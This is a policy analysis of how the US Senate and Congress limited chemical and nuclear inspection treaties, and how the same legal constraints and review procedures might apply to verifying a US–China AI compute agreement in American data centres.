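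The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, supporters and opponents had agreed on 28 conditions, and the final text left out five others that would have stopped President Clinton from ratifying. One of the five would have required Clinton to certify that the convention was effectively verifiable. That would have been hard because, according to one of the 28 conditions, the intelligence agencies had a "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor it.

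The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations, so senators couldn't openly change U.S. obligations to other members and restricted the president instead. The U.S. Senate (1997) attached 28 conditions that are "binding upon the President", and Clinton had to certify compliance with several of them before the United States could join. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, promised to carry out all 28 but insisted that they could not take away any of the president's constitutional powers.

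Under condition 18, no sample taken in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory. The convention lets inspectors send samples to outside laboratories that the OPCW has approved, which matters most when the two sides dispute a result. The condition would require inspectors in the United States to rely on an American laboratory.

Other conditions restricted American funding for the OPCW. The Senate capped the regular American contribution at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation every three years, and in most cases the president needs a joint resolution of Congress to exceed the cap. If an OPCW official leaks an American company's secrets and causes it a loss, the United States must withhold half of its annual contribution until the organisation lifts the official's legal immunity or the company is satisfied. The Senate also ordered the government to withhold half of its payments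 until the OPCW had an independent office to audit its work, but exempted the first year's contribution.

The Senate also gave itself a continuing role. The executive branch must offer two congressional committees a briefing on compliance at least four times a year. If another member's serious violation continues for a year, the president must ask the Senate for a resolution supporting continued membership. When someone proposes adding a chemical to the convention's control lists, the president must notify the Foreign Relations Committee within ten days and report on the likely effect on American industry within 60. The Senate could easily attach a similar condition to an AI agreement that lowered its compute threshold over time.

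### The 1998 implementing act

The convention took effect five days after the Senate vote, but the United States still had no law for sending foreign inspectors into private plants. Congress did not pass the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* until October 1998. Government departments then had to write regulations, and inspections of American commercial plants did not begin until 2000.

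Under the act, the government must first ask the owner's permission, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government can ask a federal judge for a warrant. For a routine inspection this is an administrative warrant, which doesn't require suspicion of wrongdoing. The judge must issue it promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the plant has to report its activities and that the OPCW chose it by the convention's procedures. For lower-risk plants the OPCW chooses by a weighted random draw. An owner who then blocks an authorised inspection faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day and can be imprisoned for up to a year.

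If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the act. The state that asked for the inspection therefore has to supply evidence that would convince an American judge. It may not want to share that evidence if it came from spies or intercepted messages.

The most sweeping clause is section 307 of the implementing act, which lets the president refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The Senate's 28 conditions contained no such power. Congress added it in the act, which needed only ordinary majorities, and it remains in force. The convention lets a member shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons during a challenge inspection, and it allows for constitutional rules on searches, but it gives members no general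 right to turn inspectors away. A president who used section 307 to do so would probably put the United States in breach.

Some provisions that look like American restrictions only repeat the convention. The act bars warrants that would bring routine inspections of lower-risk plants above 20 a year, but the convention sets the same limit. The act also excludes financial, pricing, personnel, patent and research data from inspections "unless required by the Convention".

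Other clauses protect companies from their own government. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, but staff of the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, so companies needn't fear that a weapons inspection will lead to a pollution fine. For many plants, the government and the OPCW negotiate a facility agreement that lists which equipment, computers and records inspectors may examine and which they may not. The plant's owner can help prepare the American position and, where practicable, observe the negotiations.

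### The Additional Protocol and the national security exclusion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme, some of it close to sites the agency was inspecting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that requires a state to report more of its nuclear work and lets inspectors go beyond its declared sites.

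The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require safeguards in the five states it recognises as having nuclear weapons, which include the United States. But in 1967 President Lyndon Johnson promised that the United States would accept the same inspections on its civil nuclear industry as it asked of others. *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2004) describes this offer as critical to persuading Germany and Japan, which feared a commercial disadvantage. The United States signed its own Additional Protocol on 12 June 1998 for similar reasons.

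The American version of the protocol contains the whole model text and two additions. One is the national security exclusion, which lets the United States keep the protocol from applying wherever it would give inspectors access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to places or information associated with them. The United States alone decides when the exclusion applies, and the IAEA has no right to question the decision. Mark Esper, then a Pentagon official, told senators that the government could deny access "anytime, anyplace". Within the government, the department whose activities are at stake decides whether to invoke the exclusion.

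The other addition concerns managed access, in which the inspectors come in but the host controls what they see. Any state with an Additional Protocol may use it to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that could help someone build a bomb. The United States may also use it to protect national security activities. The measures it agreed with the IAEA include:

- removing sensitive papers from offices
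- covering displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- logging off computer systems
- limiting instruments and environmental samples to the purpose of the visit
- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to part of a site

Managed access is meant for places where secret and open work happen side by side. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, told the committee that the government would use managed access only where it was confident of enough protection, and would otherwise rely on the exclusion. He also said that the exclusion did not cover mere inconvenience or paperwork.

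In April 2002 Kenneth Brill, the American ambassador to the IAEA, wrote to its director general that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of both rights and would not allow sampling at any current or former nuclear weapons production site. The agency did not reply, and the committee's staff found no sign that it objected. The Senate based its consent partly on Brill's letter.

Even with these protections, the protocol took more than ten years to come into force. George W. Bush sent it to the Senate in May 2002, but the Pentagon's concerns held up the draft implementing law. By early 2004 the committee's chairman, Richard Lugar, was complaining that officials were still trying to stall, the Arms Control Association reported in *Lugar Says Some Administration Officials Undermining Bush's Efforts on Additional Protocol*. The committee approved the protocol by 19 votes to 0, and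 the full Senate approved it unanimously on 31 March 2004, according to the association's *Senate Passes Additional Protocol*. Congress passed the implementing law in December 2006, and the protocol took effect in 2009.

The Senate's conditions required the president to promise that regulations on the exclusion, and security assessments of sites that inspectors might visit, would be ready within 180 days of ratification. The government had assessed ten sites in 1999 and 2000, but it had to revisit that work because the assumptions behind it no longer held.

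The implementing law (*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation* in the U.S. Code) narrowed the protocol further, mainly by restricting environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect dust, soil, water or air and test it for traces of nuclear material. Sampling is one of the IAEA's best ways to find activity that a state has hidden. Under the law, the United States may allow it only if the president reports to Congress that the particular use is necessary to help the IAEA find undeclared activity in states without nuclear weapons, and that it will not expose national security information. The law also specifies that "setting a good example of cooperation" does not count as necessary, although Congress acknowledged in the law's opening findings that setting an example was the main reason for joining.

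Congress also reviews which sites appear on the American list. The president must send it the proposed declaration, and any later changes, 60 days before they go to the IAEA. A similar review applies to the older list of civil nuclear facilities open to inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil nuclear plants, says on its page *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* that this older list goes to the IAEA only if Congress does not object.

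The table compares the two implementing laws.

| Issue | Chemical act, 1998 | Additional Protocol act, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner refuses entry | Government needs a warrant | Government needs a warrant, except for some visits at two hours' notice or less |
| Grounds for an ordinary warrant | Site chosen under the convention's procedures | Site chosen by neutral criteria, or probable cause to believe a report is wrong |
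| Samples | May not go to foreign laboratories | No environmental sampling without a presidential report to Congress |
| Security | President may refuse any inspection | Weapons and military sites of direct security significance stay off the list |
| Escorts | FBI agent with every team | US government staff at all times |
| Longest sentence for obstruction | One year | Five years |

### What the Constitution requires

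Some of these limits were political choices, but the Constitution required others. A treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights, as the Supreme Court's leading opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) explained, and the Senate repeated the point in its conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a case about housing inspections, the Supreme Court held that officials need a warrant if the occupant refuses entry, but that they can get one without evidence against that particular occupant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court applied this to workplaces, siding with the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing firm who had turned away a safety inspector who had no warrant. The Court said an inspector could get a warrant by showing that the firm had been chosen under a general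 plan based on neutral criteria. Congress adopted this standard for inspections under the Additional Protocol, for which the U.S. Code allows a warrant based on a "reasonable general administrative plan based upon specific neutral criteria".

The Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few industries with a long history of close regulation. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a vehicle scrapyard. The Court is unlikely to add data centres soon. In the same case, it struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners could not contest a demand before facing punishment. A law that made companies open their chip records to inspectors would probably need to let the companies contest a demand first.

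The government might try to avoid the warrant problem by making companies agree to inspections in return for a contract or licence. Congress ruled this out for chemicals in the 1998 act, which bars the government from making anyone give up a constitutional right as a condition of a contract or any other federal benefit. An AI law without that clause could make consent to inspections a condition of export licences or subsidies, though companies would probably challenge it in court.

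The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. The chemical act therefore lets a company sue the United States if an international inspector steals or leaks its secrets. The company must give a year's notice, during which the government tries to get redress by diplomacy. In court, the company must first present enough evidence to support its claim, and the government must then disprove it. If the government has to pay, it is supposed to recover the money from those responsible. The act also imposes sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector and any foreign company that knowingly helped with the leak, and for at least five years on any foreign government that knowingly helped.

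Another question is whether a treaty lets Congress legislate on matters that the Constitution otherwise leaves to the states. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law on migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Britain. The chemical act reopened the issue when federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, with using a chemical weapon. Bond had spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn to her thumb.

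In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices ruled in Bond's favour. Six of them avoided the constitutional question and held only that Congress had not clearly intended the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention to reach a purely local crime. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas argued that a treaty gives Congress no law-making power it would otherwise lack. If a majority ever took that view, many treaties would be harder to carry out, but an AI treaty would be less affected than most because chips and cloud services cross state lines, so Congress could regulate most of them under its power over interstate commerce. The main lesson of the case is that a law meant to cover small local users of AI should state this clearly.

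### What inspectors have done under these limits

The IAEA has made little use of its new nuclear inspection rights in the United States. According to *Implementation of IAEA Safeguards within the United States*, a 2021 presentation by David Hanks of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency had made only two visits under the Additional Protocol, both in 2010. It visited a nuclear fuel plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, and a metals company in Boyertown, Pennsylvania.

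The IAEA carried out far more inspections under the older voluntary agreement than under the protocol. It made about 200 between 1980 and 1993 and about 600 between 1993 and 2009. The later inspections, which the United States requested and paid for, were mostly to monitor material it had removed from its weapons stocks. By 2021 the IAEA was routinely inspecting only one American site, a storage facility at the Savannah River nuclear complex in South Carolina. Under the protocol, the NRC has submitted several hundred entries to the American declarations since 2009.

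The chemical inspectors visited private plants and monitored the destruction of the declared American stockpile, which the United States completed in July 2023. The government ran the destruction sites, so the rules on owners' consent mattered little there. No member requested a challenge inspection in any country during the convention's first 25 years, so the situation for which Congress wrote the criminal warrant rule did not arise in that period.

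Other states may have had reason to copy these clauses, but it is harder to show that they did. Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has the same duties, and arms control specialists warned that other parliaments could adopt the American sampling ban and power to refuse inspections. The United States would then struggle to object if a suspected cheat cited its own version of these clauses.

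Other states have found it harder to copy the American national security exclusion under the Additional Protocol. States without nuclear weapons have no right to it, although Iran's parliament later cut inspections back by other means. The other nuclear-weapon states mostly accepted less of the protocol in the first place. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Britain agreed only to a limited version of the article on wide-area sampling, under which it might allow sampling meant to detect secret work in states without nuclear weapons. Brooks testified that the United States was the only nuclear-weapon state to accept the whole model text.

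### Did the limits gut verification?

The case against the American limits is that they weakened the checks most likely to catch cheating. A state hiding a weapons programme will not declare it, so routine visits to declared sites will probably miss it. Challenge inspections and environmental sampling exist to find what a state has left out, and Congress restricted those two most heavily. If a country can also refuse any inspection on security grounds without giving reasons, other countries have to trust that it is complying.

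Defenders reply that the limits helped win consent and weakened the agreements little. The chemical convention passed with only seven votes to spare, so it would have failed if eight supporters had changed sides. Some senators probably would not have voted yes without the conditions, though 26 voted no even with them. The Additional Protocol, with its much broader exclusion, passed unanimously.

For nuclear inspections, the defenders of these limits have the better argument. The United States openly has nuclear weapons, so the IAEA has no reason to search for a secret programme there. Susan Burk of the State Department told senators that inspections in the United States served the "political purpose" of showing support for the system. The administration had assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the chance of any inspection was very low.

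The American example's effect on other states is less clear. By March 2004, 81 states had signed Additional Protocols and 39 had brought them into force. About 140 have them in force today. Brooks believed that fewer would have agreed if the United States had not accepted the full text for itself. The early adopters acted years before the American protocol took effect, so its signing may have influenced them, but inspections under it could not have.

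The defence is weaker for chemical weapons. The United States has promised to have none, and other members have good reason to check that it doesn't. A president who refused a challenge inspection would deny them the evidence they needed. This has done little harm so far only because nobody has requested such an inspection. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be closer to the chemical case, because each side would suspect the other of hiding forbidden work, and a right to refuse inspections would protect cheating as well as legitimate secrets.

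### The same clauses in a data centre

Suppose an American data centre stores the weights of an unreleased AI model and the files of thousands of cloud customers, and does some computing for the armed forces. Congress approves an AI agreement and copies the inspection clauses from the chemical and nuclear laws.

Routine visits would cause the fewest legal problems. If the operator refused entry, the government could get an administrative warrant by showing that the inspecting body had chosen the site by neutral rules. Inspectors could then count chips and check seals. A limit on the number of visits could still make them too rare to deter anyone. If the agreement allowed 20 random inspections a year and covered 400 data centres, each would be inspected about once every 20 years on average.

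An inspection prompted by suspicion would be harder to carry out. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, treats the chemical and nuclear agencies as possible models for AI and notes that a challenge inspection can start within 12 hours of notification. Under the chemical act, however, a reluctant owner could force the government to show probable cause first. A satellite image of new cooling equipment might not be enough, because large data centres have many lawful uses. A judge would also need to know which American law the operator had broken, so Congress would have to make the banned training a domestic offence. Meanwhile, the operator could stop the training run and delete its logs within minutes, whereas chemical production often leaves much longer-lasting traces.

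Under the 2006 US law, officials may enter without consent or a warrant, as far as the Fourth Amendment permits, when the agreement allows two hours' notice or less. The IAEA can give such short notice when its inspectors are already on the site for another reason. For an AI agreement, this would be a reason to keep inspectors or cameras permanently at the largest data centres.

Managed access would need rethinking for data centres. At a nuclear plant, inspectors mainly want to see the nuclear material, so the host can cover the computers and log them off without hindering the visit. In a data centre, inspectors come to check the computers themselves. With the screens off, they could still count the chips but could not learn what work the chips were doing. The current American rule for nuclear visits, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), could serve as a starting point. If managed access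 stops inspectors from meeting their aims, the host must make every reasonable effort to give them another way. In a data centre, that might mean readings of power use and network traffic.

The ban on sending samples abroad would interfere with the workload checks that Scher and Thiergart propose, because the records that verifiers re-run are the digital equivalent of samples. If those records could not leave the United States, the shared data centre for re-running them would have to be there, and China would presumably insist on another in China. The cryptographic commitments that Harack and colleagues describe would be less of a problem, since they don't reveal the data. A well-drafted law could let the commitments leave the country while the data stayed.

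Congress has also twice denied inspectors access to research data unless the agreement requires it. An AI developer could argue that nearly all its work is research and that its training logs are research data, so negotiators would have to specify in the agreement which records inspectors may see.

The compensation rules could be hard to apply to a theft of model weights. Copying weights leaves the owner's copy intact, so it could be difficult to show that an inspector took them. Under the chemical act, one factor courts must consider is whether the technology has appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. This makes sense for a secret chemical process, but rival AI developers often reach similar results within months without stealing anything, so a similar model appearing abroad would prove little. A single successful claim over a leading model might also cost the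 Treasury many times the $25 million a year that the Senate was willing to pay the OPCW. Legislators would therefore have good reason to forbid inspectors from copying weights at all.

Inspections of cloud data centers would involve a new party, the customers. Under the chemical and nuclear laws, inspectors seek consent from whoever owns or runs the site, but a cloud company also stores other people's files, and federal law already restricts when it may disclose the contents of customers' communications. Congress would need to decide whether an operator's consent, or a warrant for the building, also covered customers' data. The easiest rule would be to bar inspectors from seeing that data. A developer could then rent computing power as a customer and do forbidden training where inspectors could not look, so they would still need a way to check how much computing each customer used.

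Military work would cause the greatest difficulty. The 2006 law keeps military and nuclear weapons sites off the list if they have direct national security significance. The protocol's own exclusion also covers places "associated with such activities". Nuclear weapons work mostly happens at dedicated government sites, but the armed forces also buy computing from commercial cloud companies. Read broadly, the same words could exempt a whole commercial data centre from inspection because of one military customer. A government could even move a military contract into a data centre to keep inspectors out.

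Congress could reduce the problem by excluding only the racks of chips that do military work and letting inspectors into the rest of the building under managed access. Inspectors would still need some assurance that the excluded racks were not training a forbidden model. China could claim the same right, so legislators who wanted a broad exclusion at home would have to accept one in China. If the Pentagon alone decided what to exclude, without giving reasons, foreign inspectors could not tell whether a refusal protected military secrets or hid a forbidden training run.

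## Agreements made without a treaty vote

An American president can make promises to other governments without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Presidents have mostly sent arms control agreements to the Senate, but an AI agreement might not count as arms control, and a president who expects to lose a treaty vote will look for another form of agreement.

The quickest option is a sole executive agreement, which rests on the president's own constitutional powers over diplomacy and the armed forces. The United States and the Soviet Union used such agreements to set up their crisis hotline in 1963 and to adopt rules for dangerous encounters between their warships in 1972. The Supreme Court has treated these agreements as binding since the 1930s. But they can't override an act of Congress or let a president spend money that Congress hasn't provided. They also don't give inspectors the right to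 enter private buildings. If a president signed one that admitted Chinese inspectors to American data centres, the owners could turn them away, because Congress would have created no warrant procedure like the one in the chemical weapons act.

A political commitment is a promise that neither government regards as legally binding. The 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions, was a political commitment. In November 2015, the State Department told a congressman that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a political commitment about AI in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they included no means of checking compliance.

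A congressional-executive agreement is binding, and the president needs ordinary majorities in both houses to make it. Most large trade agreements take this form. The Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993 by 61 votes to 38, five votes short of the two-thirds majority a treaty needs. Opponents later sued, arguing that it should have been a treaty, and in 2001 a federal appeals court declined to decide the question.

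Trade agreements also benefited from Congress's advance promise to vote on them quickly and without amendments. An AI agreement would have no such promise, and most bills need 60 senators to end debate. It would therefore need seven fewer Senate votes than a treaty, but it would also need a majority in the House. But one bill could both approve the agreement and give inspectors their legal powers, which might avoid some of the delay that Kelley and Pevehouse found when a treaty needs separate legislation.

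### Would a compute cap need Congress?

A 1961 law, now 22 U.S.C. 2573, bars the government from taking on an obligation to reduce or limit American armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with a further act of Congress.

Richard Nixon used both routes in 1972 for the two documents produced by the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. He sent the limits on missile defences, which were meant to last, to the Senate as a treaty. He sent the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years, to both houses. They approved it by large majorities in a joint resolution, which the president signs like any other law. Congress also used the resolution to ask for equal limits in any later treaty, so avoiding a treaty vote did not avoid conditions.

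When the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union each announced that they would keep observing it while talks continued. Congress had approved the agreement for five years and did not vote on an extension. The Carter administration could say that it had only stated its policy and taken on no obligation.

Whether the 1961 law covers a cap on training compute depends first on whether the cap would limit "armaments". Most of the developers affected would be companies, and chips in a commercial data centre are not weapons in any ordinary sense. But China would be very unlikely to accept a cap that exempted the Pentagon, and a cap that also covered models trained for cyberattacks or for choosing targets would look much more like a limit on armaments. The cap's supporters would be in an awkward position, because many of them would be arguing that advanced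 AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons while telling Congress that limiting it has no military significance.

The word "obligation" leaves another gap, because a political commitment creates no legal obligation. A president's lawyers could also point out that the statute forbids actions taken under an act of Congress, and argue that an agreement resting only on the president's constitutional powers falls outside it. Senators have resisted this kind of reasoning. When they approved New START and several earlier treaties, they declared that they would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties, which excludes even the alternative the 1961 law allows, an act of Congress. The declaration doesn't bind the House or a later Senate. Courts are unlikely to settle the matter, because members of Congress can seldom sue a president over a vote they were denied.

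In practice, the 1961 law would make it little harder to cap companies, because binding them for long would take legislation anyway, and that legislation would satisfy the statute. The law matters more for a promise about the government's own work. A president could, without any new statute, order military laboratories not to train a model above a certain size, so if China wanted that promise to be binding, the 1961 law might be the main legal obstacle.

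### Reports and spending bans

Congress found out in the late 1960s and early 1970s that presidents had made secret military agreements with several Asian governments. In 1972 it passed the Case Act, later called the Case-Zablocki Act, which required the State Department to send Congress the text of every executive agreement within 60 days after the agreement took effect. For its first fifty years, the law did not cover political commitments.

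A 2022 amendment closed much of that gap. The State Department must now report monthly and explain the legal authority for each agreement. It must also hand over non-binding documents that could significantly affect foreign policy, or that the chair or senior minority member of a foreign affairs committee has asked about in writing. The amendment exempts non-binding documents made under the powers of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so an AI pledge that the White House arranged through the Pentagon might never reach the committees this way.

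Reports give Congress no vote, but Congress can use them to decide what to hold hearings on and what to stop funding. The best-known ban on funding work with China is the Wolf Amendment, named after Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds science agencies. Since 2011 it has barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending their budgets on bilateral cooperation with China, unless Congress specifically authorises the work or the agency certifies in advance that it carries no risk of leaking sensitive technology.

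The White House science office tested the ban almost immediately by hosting Chinese officials in May 2011. The Justice Department advised that Congress could not use its control of spending to block the president's diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the visit. Nobody was prosecuted, but the ban has restricted American space agencies' dealings with China ever since.

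Congress could impose a similar ban on AI verification with a single sentence in an annual spending bill. A president who objected would have to veto the funding of whole departments to block it. The ban could stop American officials from meeting Chinese inspectors, or a laboratory from sharing the design of a monitoring device, even if Congress had never voted on the agreement itself.

### The AI incident channel with China

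In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, the kind of arrangement a president can make alone. It was not submitted to the Senate as a treaty, and Congress appears not to have voted on it. Close precedents include the 1963 hotline and the nuclear risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow set up by executive agreement in 1987 to exchange notices of missile launches.

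Congress can still have a say after an arrangement is made. If the two governments put it in writing, the State Department may have to send the text to congressional committees, whether or not it is binding. If the White House science office helps run the channel, the Wolf Amendment could apply to that office's share of the work.

Officials can also tell Beijing only what they know, so the channel may carry little until Congress requires companies to report their incidents.

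### Reviewing the Iran deal

Congress can also demand a chance to reject an agreement that the president makes without its approval. In March 2015, while Barack Obama's officials were negotiating with Iran, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Two months later, to give itself that chance, Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. Obama had threatened to veto the bill but signed it once it was clear that Congress could override a veto.

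The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 covered any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, binding or not, so it applied even to a deal described as a political commitment. The president had to send Congress the text and all annexes within five days, with a State Department assessment of how well the United States could verify Iran's compliance. Congress then had 30 days to vote, or 60 if the deal arrived in the summer of 2015. Until the review ended, the president could not lift the sanctions that Congress had imposed. This pause mattered because Iran had agreed to the deal to have sanctions lifted.

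To block the Iran nuclear deal, opponents in Congress needed to pass a resolution of disapproval. On 10 September 2015, a Senate motion to end debate on the resolution failed 58 to 42, two votes short of the 60 required. All 54 Republicans and four Democrats supported the motion. Further attempts that month also failed, so the Senate never voted on the resolution itself and Obama had nothing to veto. If the deal had been a treaty, 34 of those 58 votes would have been enough to defeat it.

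During the review, the administration said it did not have the texts of separate, confidential arrangements between Iran and the IAEA for investigating past weapons work, including at a military site called Parchin. The House resolved by 245 votes to 186 that the president had therefore not complied with the act. An AI inspectorate would probably also make confidential arrangements with each host, to protect details of data centres' layout and security, and it would then face the same complaint. Legislators could be asked to judge inspections without anyone in their own government being allowed to give them the details.

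The act is still in force and came up again in June 2026, when Donald Trump announced a memorandum of understanding to end the war with Iran. Lawmakers, including many Republicans, knew little about the memorandum's contents, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal* (2026). The News International's *Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress* (2026) reports that the White House gave Congress the text a day after Trump signed it.

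It was unclear whether the memorandum counted as a nuclear agreement, because it left Iran's nuclear programme to 60 days of further talks. Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026) quotes Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Tim Kaine, a Democrat, both insisting that any final nuclear deal must come to Congress. Republicans had wanted the act as a check on Obama, but it had become an obstacle to a Republican president. In *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026), the lawyer Tess Bridgeman argued that Congress should repeal it, because the alternatives were to prolong a disastrous war or to ignore the law.

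### Reviewing nuclear cooperation

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets a permanent review process for nuclear cooperation agreements, which the United States must have with a country before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel there. The president sends each agreement to Congress. If it meets the act's standards, it takes effect after 90 days unless both houses pass a joint resolution against it.

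The two houses of Congress could once block these agreements with a resolution that did not need the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overturn executive decisions this way, and Congress then changed the rule to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto.

Congress can still attach conditions by passing a law, as it did to a nuclear cooperation agreement with China that Ronald Reagan's administration signed in July 1985. Congress approved the agreement that December but barred exports until the president certified, among other things, that China had given adequate assurances about not helping other countries build nuclear weapons. No president did so until Bill Clinton in January 1998. Although the agreement was in force for most of those 12 years, American companies could not sell reactors under it. Congress could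 similarly approve an AI agreement with China but bar the exchange of monitoring equipment until the president met a certification requirement that would be hard to satisfy.

Trump's agreement with Saudi Arabia, signed in July 2026, is the latest to go through the process. It would last 30 years and allow American reactors in the kingdom. After a two-year joint study, it could also lead to uranium enrichment there, which can produce reactor fuel or, taken further, material for a bomb. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explains that most such agreements expect the partner to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol. This one instead has its own safeguards arrangement, which covers only the installations under the agreement.

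Inspectors would therefore have fewer rights than the protocol gives them. They would have no assured access to undeclared sites and could not take environmental samples over wide areas, according to an Arms Control Association issue brief of November 2026 that urged senators to reject the deal. They also could not visit research sites without nuclear material, such as a workshop developing enrichment centrifuges. Checks on AI chips sold abroad could have the same weakness. If they covered only data centres that held American chips, a buyer could do forbidden work in a nearby data centre with non-American chips.

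James Risch, the Republican who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Jeanne Shaheen, its senior Democrat, had each said that an agreement with Saudi Arabia must meet the "gold standard", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*. That standard requires a country to give up enrichment and reprocessing and adopt the Additional Protocol, as the United Arab Emirates did. The Saudi agreement requires neither. The association complains that Congress nevertheless held no public hearings and that key documents remain classified. Under a review law, an agreement takes effect if legislators do nothing, whereas their inaction blocks a treaty.

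Section 123 does give a minority a way to get a vote on a resolution of disapproval, because the committee loses control of the resolution if it hasn't dealt with it within 45 days. Democratic senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced theirs on 15 October, so they could bring it to a vote after 29 November, according to *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, a statement from Merkley's office (Krakoff, 2026). Supporters of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had no such right when Helms kept it in committee for almost two years.

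The 90 days exclude breaks of more than three days in the congressional session, so the period lasts longer than 90 calendar days. AGSI dates the submission to 24 July, while Reuters reports put it in August. The senators expected a vote before 13 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13*.

At the start of December, the Senate had still not voted on the resolution to block the Saudi nuclear agreement. The sponsors expected a vote within days, but the resolution was unlikely to win majorities in both houses, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month. It will therefore most likely enter into force without either house having voted for it.

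The dispute would continue even then, because Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. The Express Tribune reports that Merkley and Markey intend to keep trying to stop the agreement or add restrictions to it. Markey has also introduced the *No Nuclear Weapons for Saudi Arabia Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would let a nuclear agreement with the kingdom take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. Trump has added to the uncertainty by insisting that cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel, although the agreement's text contains no such condition.

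### Thirty-four votes to block, or to save

Under either review law, a joint resolution of disapproval goes to the president, who will veto it, so opponents need two-thirds of both houses to stop an agreement. Thirty-four senators, enough to defeat a treaty, can therefore protect an agreement made in another form by voting against the override. So can 146 members of the House, since an override must pass there too. The table assumes that every member votes and that the president wants the agreement.

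| Form of agreement | Who has to win the vote | Votes that stop it | Votes that save it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Supporters | 34 senators | 67 senators |
| Congressional-executive agreement, ordinary rules | Supporters | 41 senators by prolonging debate, or a majority against it in either house | 60 senators and 218 representatives |
| Deal reviewed under the 2015 Iran act | Opponents | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 41 senators by prolonging debate; after a veto, 34 senators or 146 representatives |
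| Nuclear cooperation agreement under Section 123 | Opponents | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 34 senators or 146 representatives, after a veto |

Obama's aides counted votes on this basis in 2015. On 2 September Barbara Mikulski of Maryland became the 34th senator to back the Iran deal, giving Obama enough votes to sustain a veto. Eight more senators backed the deal over the following week, which made a veto unnecessary.

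Arms sales to other countries follow a similar rule, so a simple majority in Congress can't block a sale if the president vetoes its resolution. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions to stop $8.1 billion of weapons sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed them. The Senate voted to override by 45 to 40, 45 to 39 and 46 to 41, according to Worthy News' *Senate bows to Trump vetoes, allows Saudi arms sales*. These votes fell short of the two-thirds needed, and the sales went ahead.

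A president with about 40 reliable senators could protect an AI agreement in the same way, but only if the agreement needed nothing further from Congress. The Iran deal met that condition. Congress had already written waivers into its sanctions laws, so Obama could suspend most of the sanctions without a new vote, and the inspections were in Iran rather than the United States. A president could also share satellite findings or attach location checks to chip export licences under existing powers. A promise to China to allow inspections of American data centres would not meet the condition, because carrying it out would require a statute and probably money, and neither a veto nor 40 senators can make Congress pass either.

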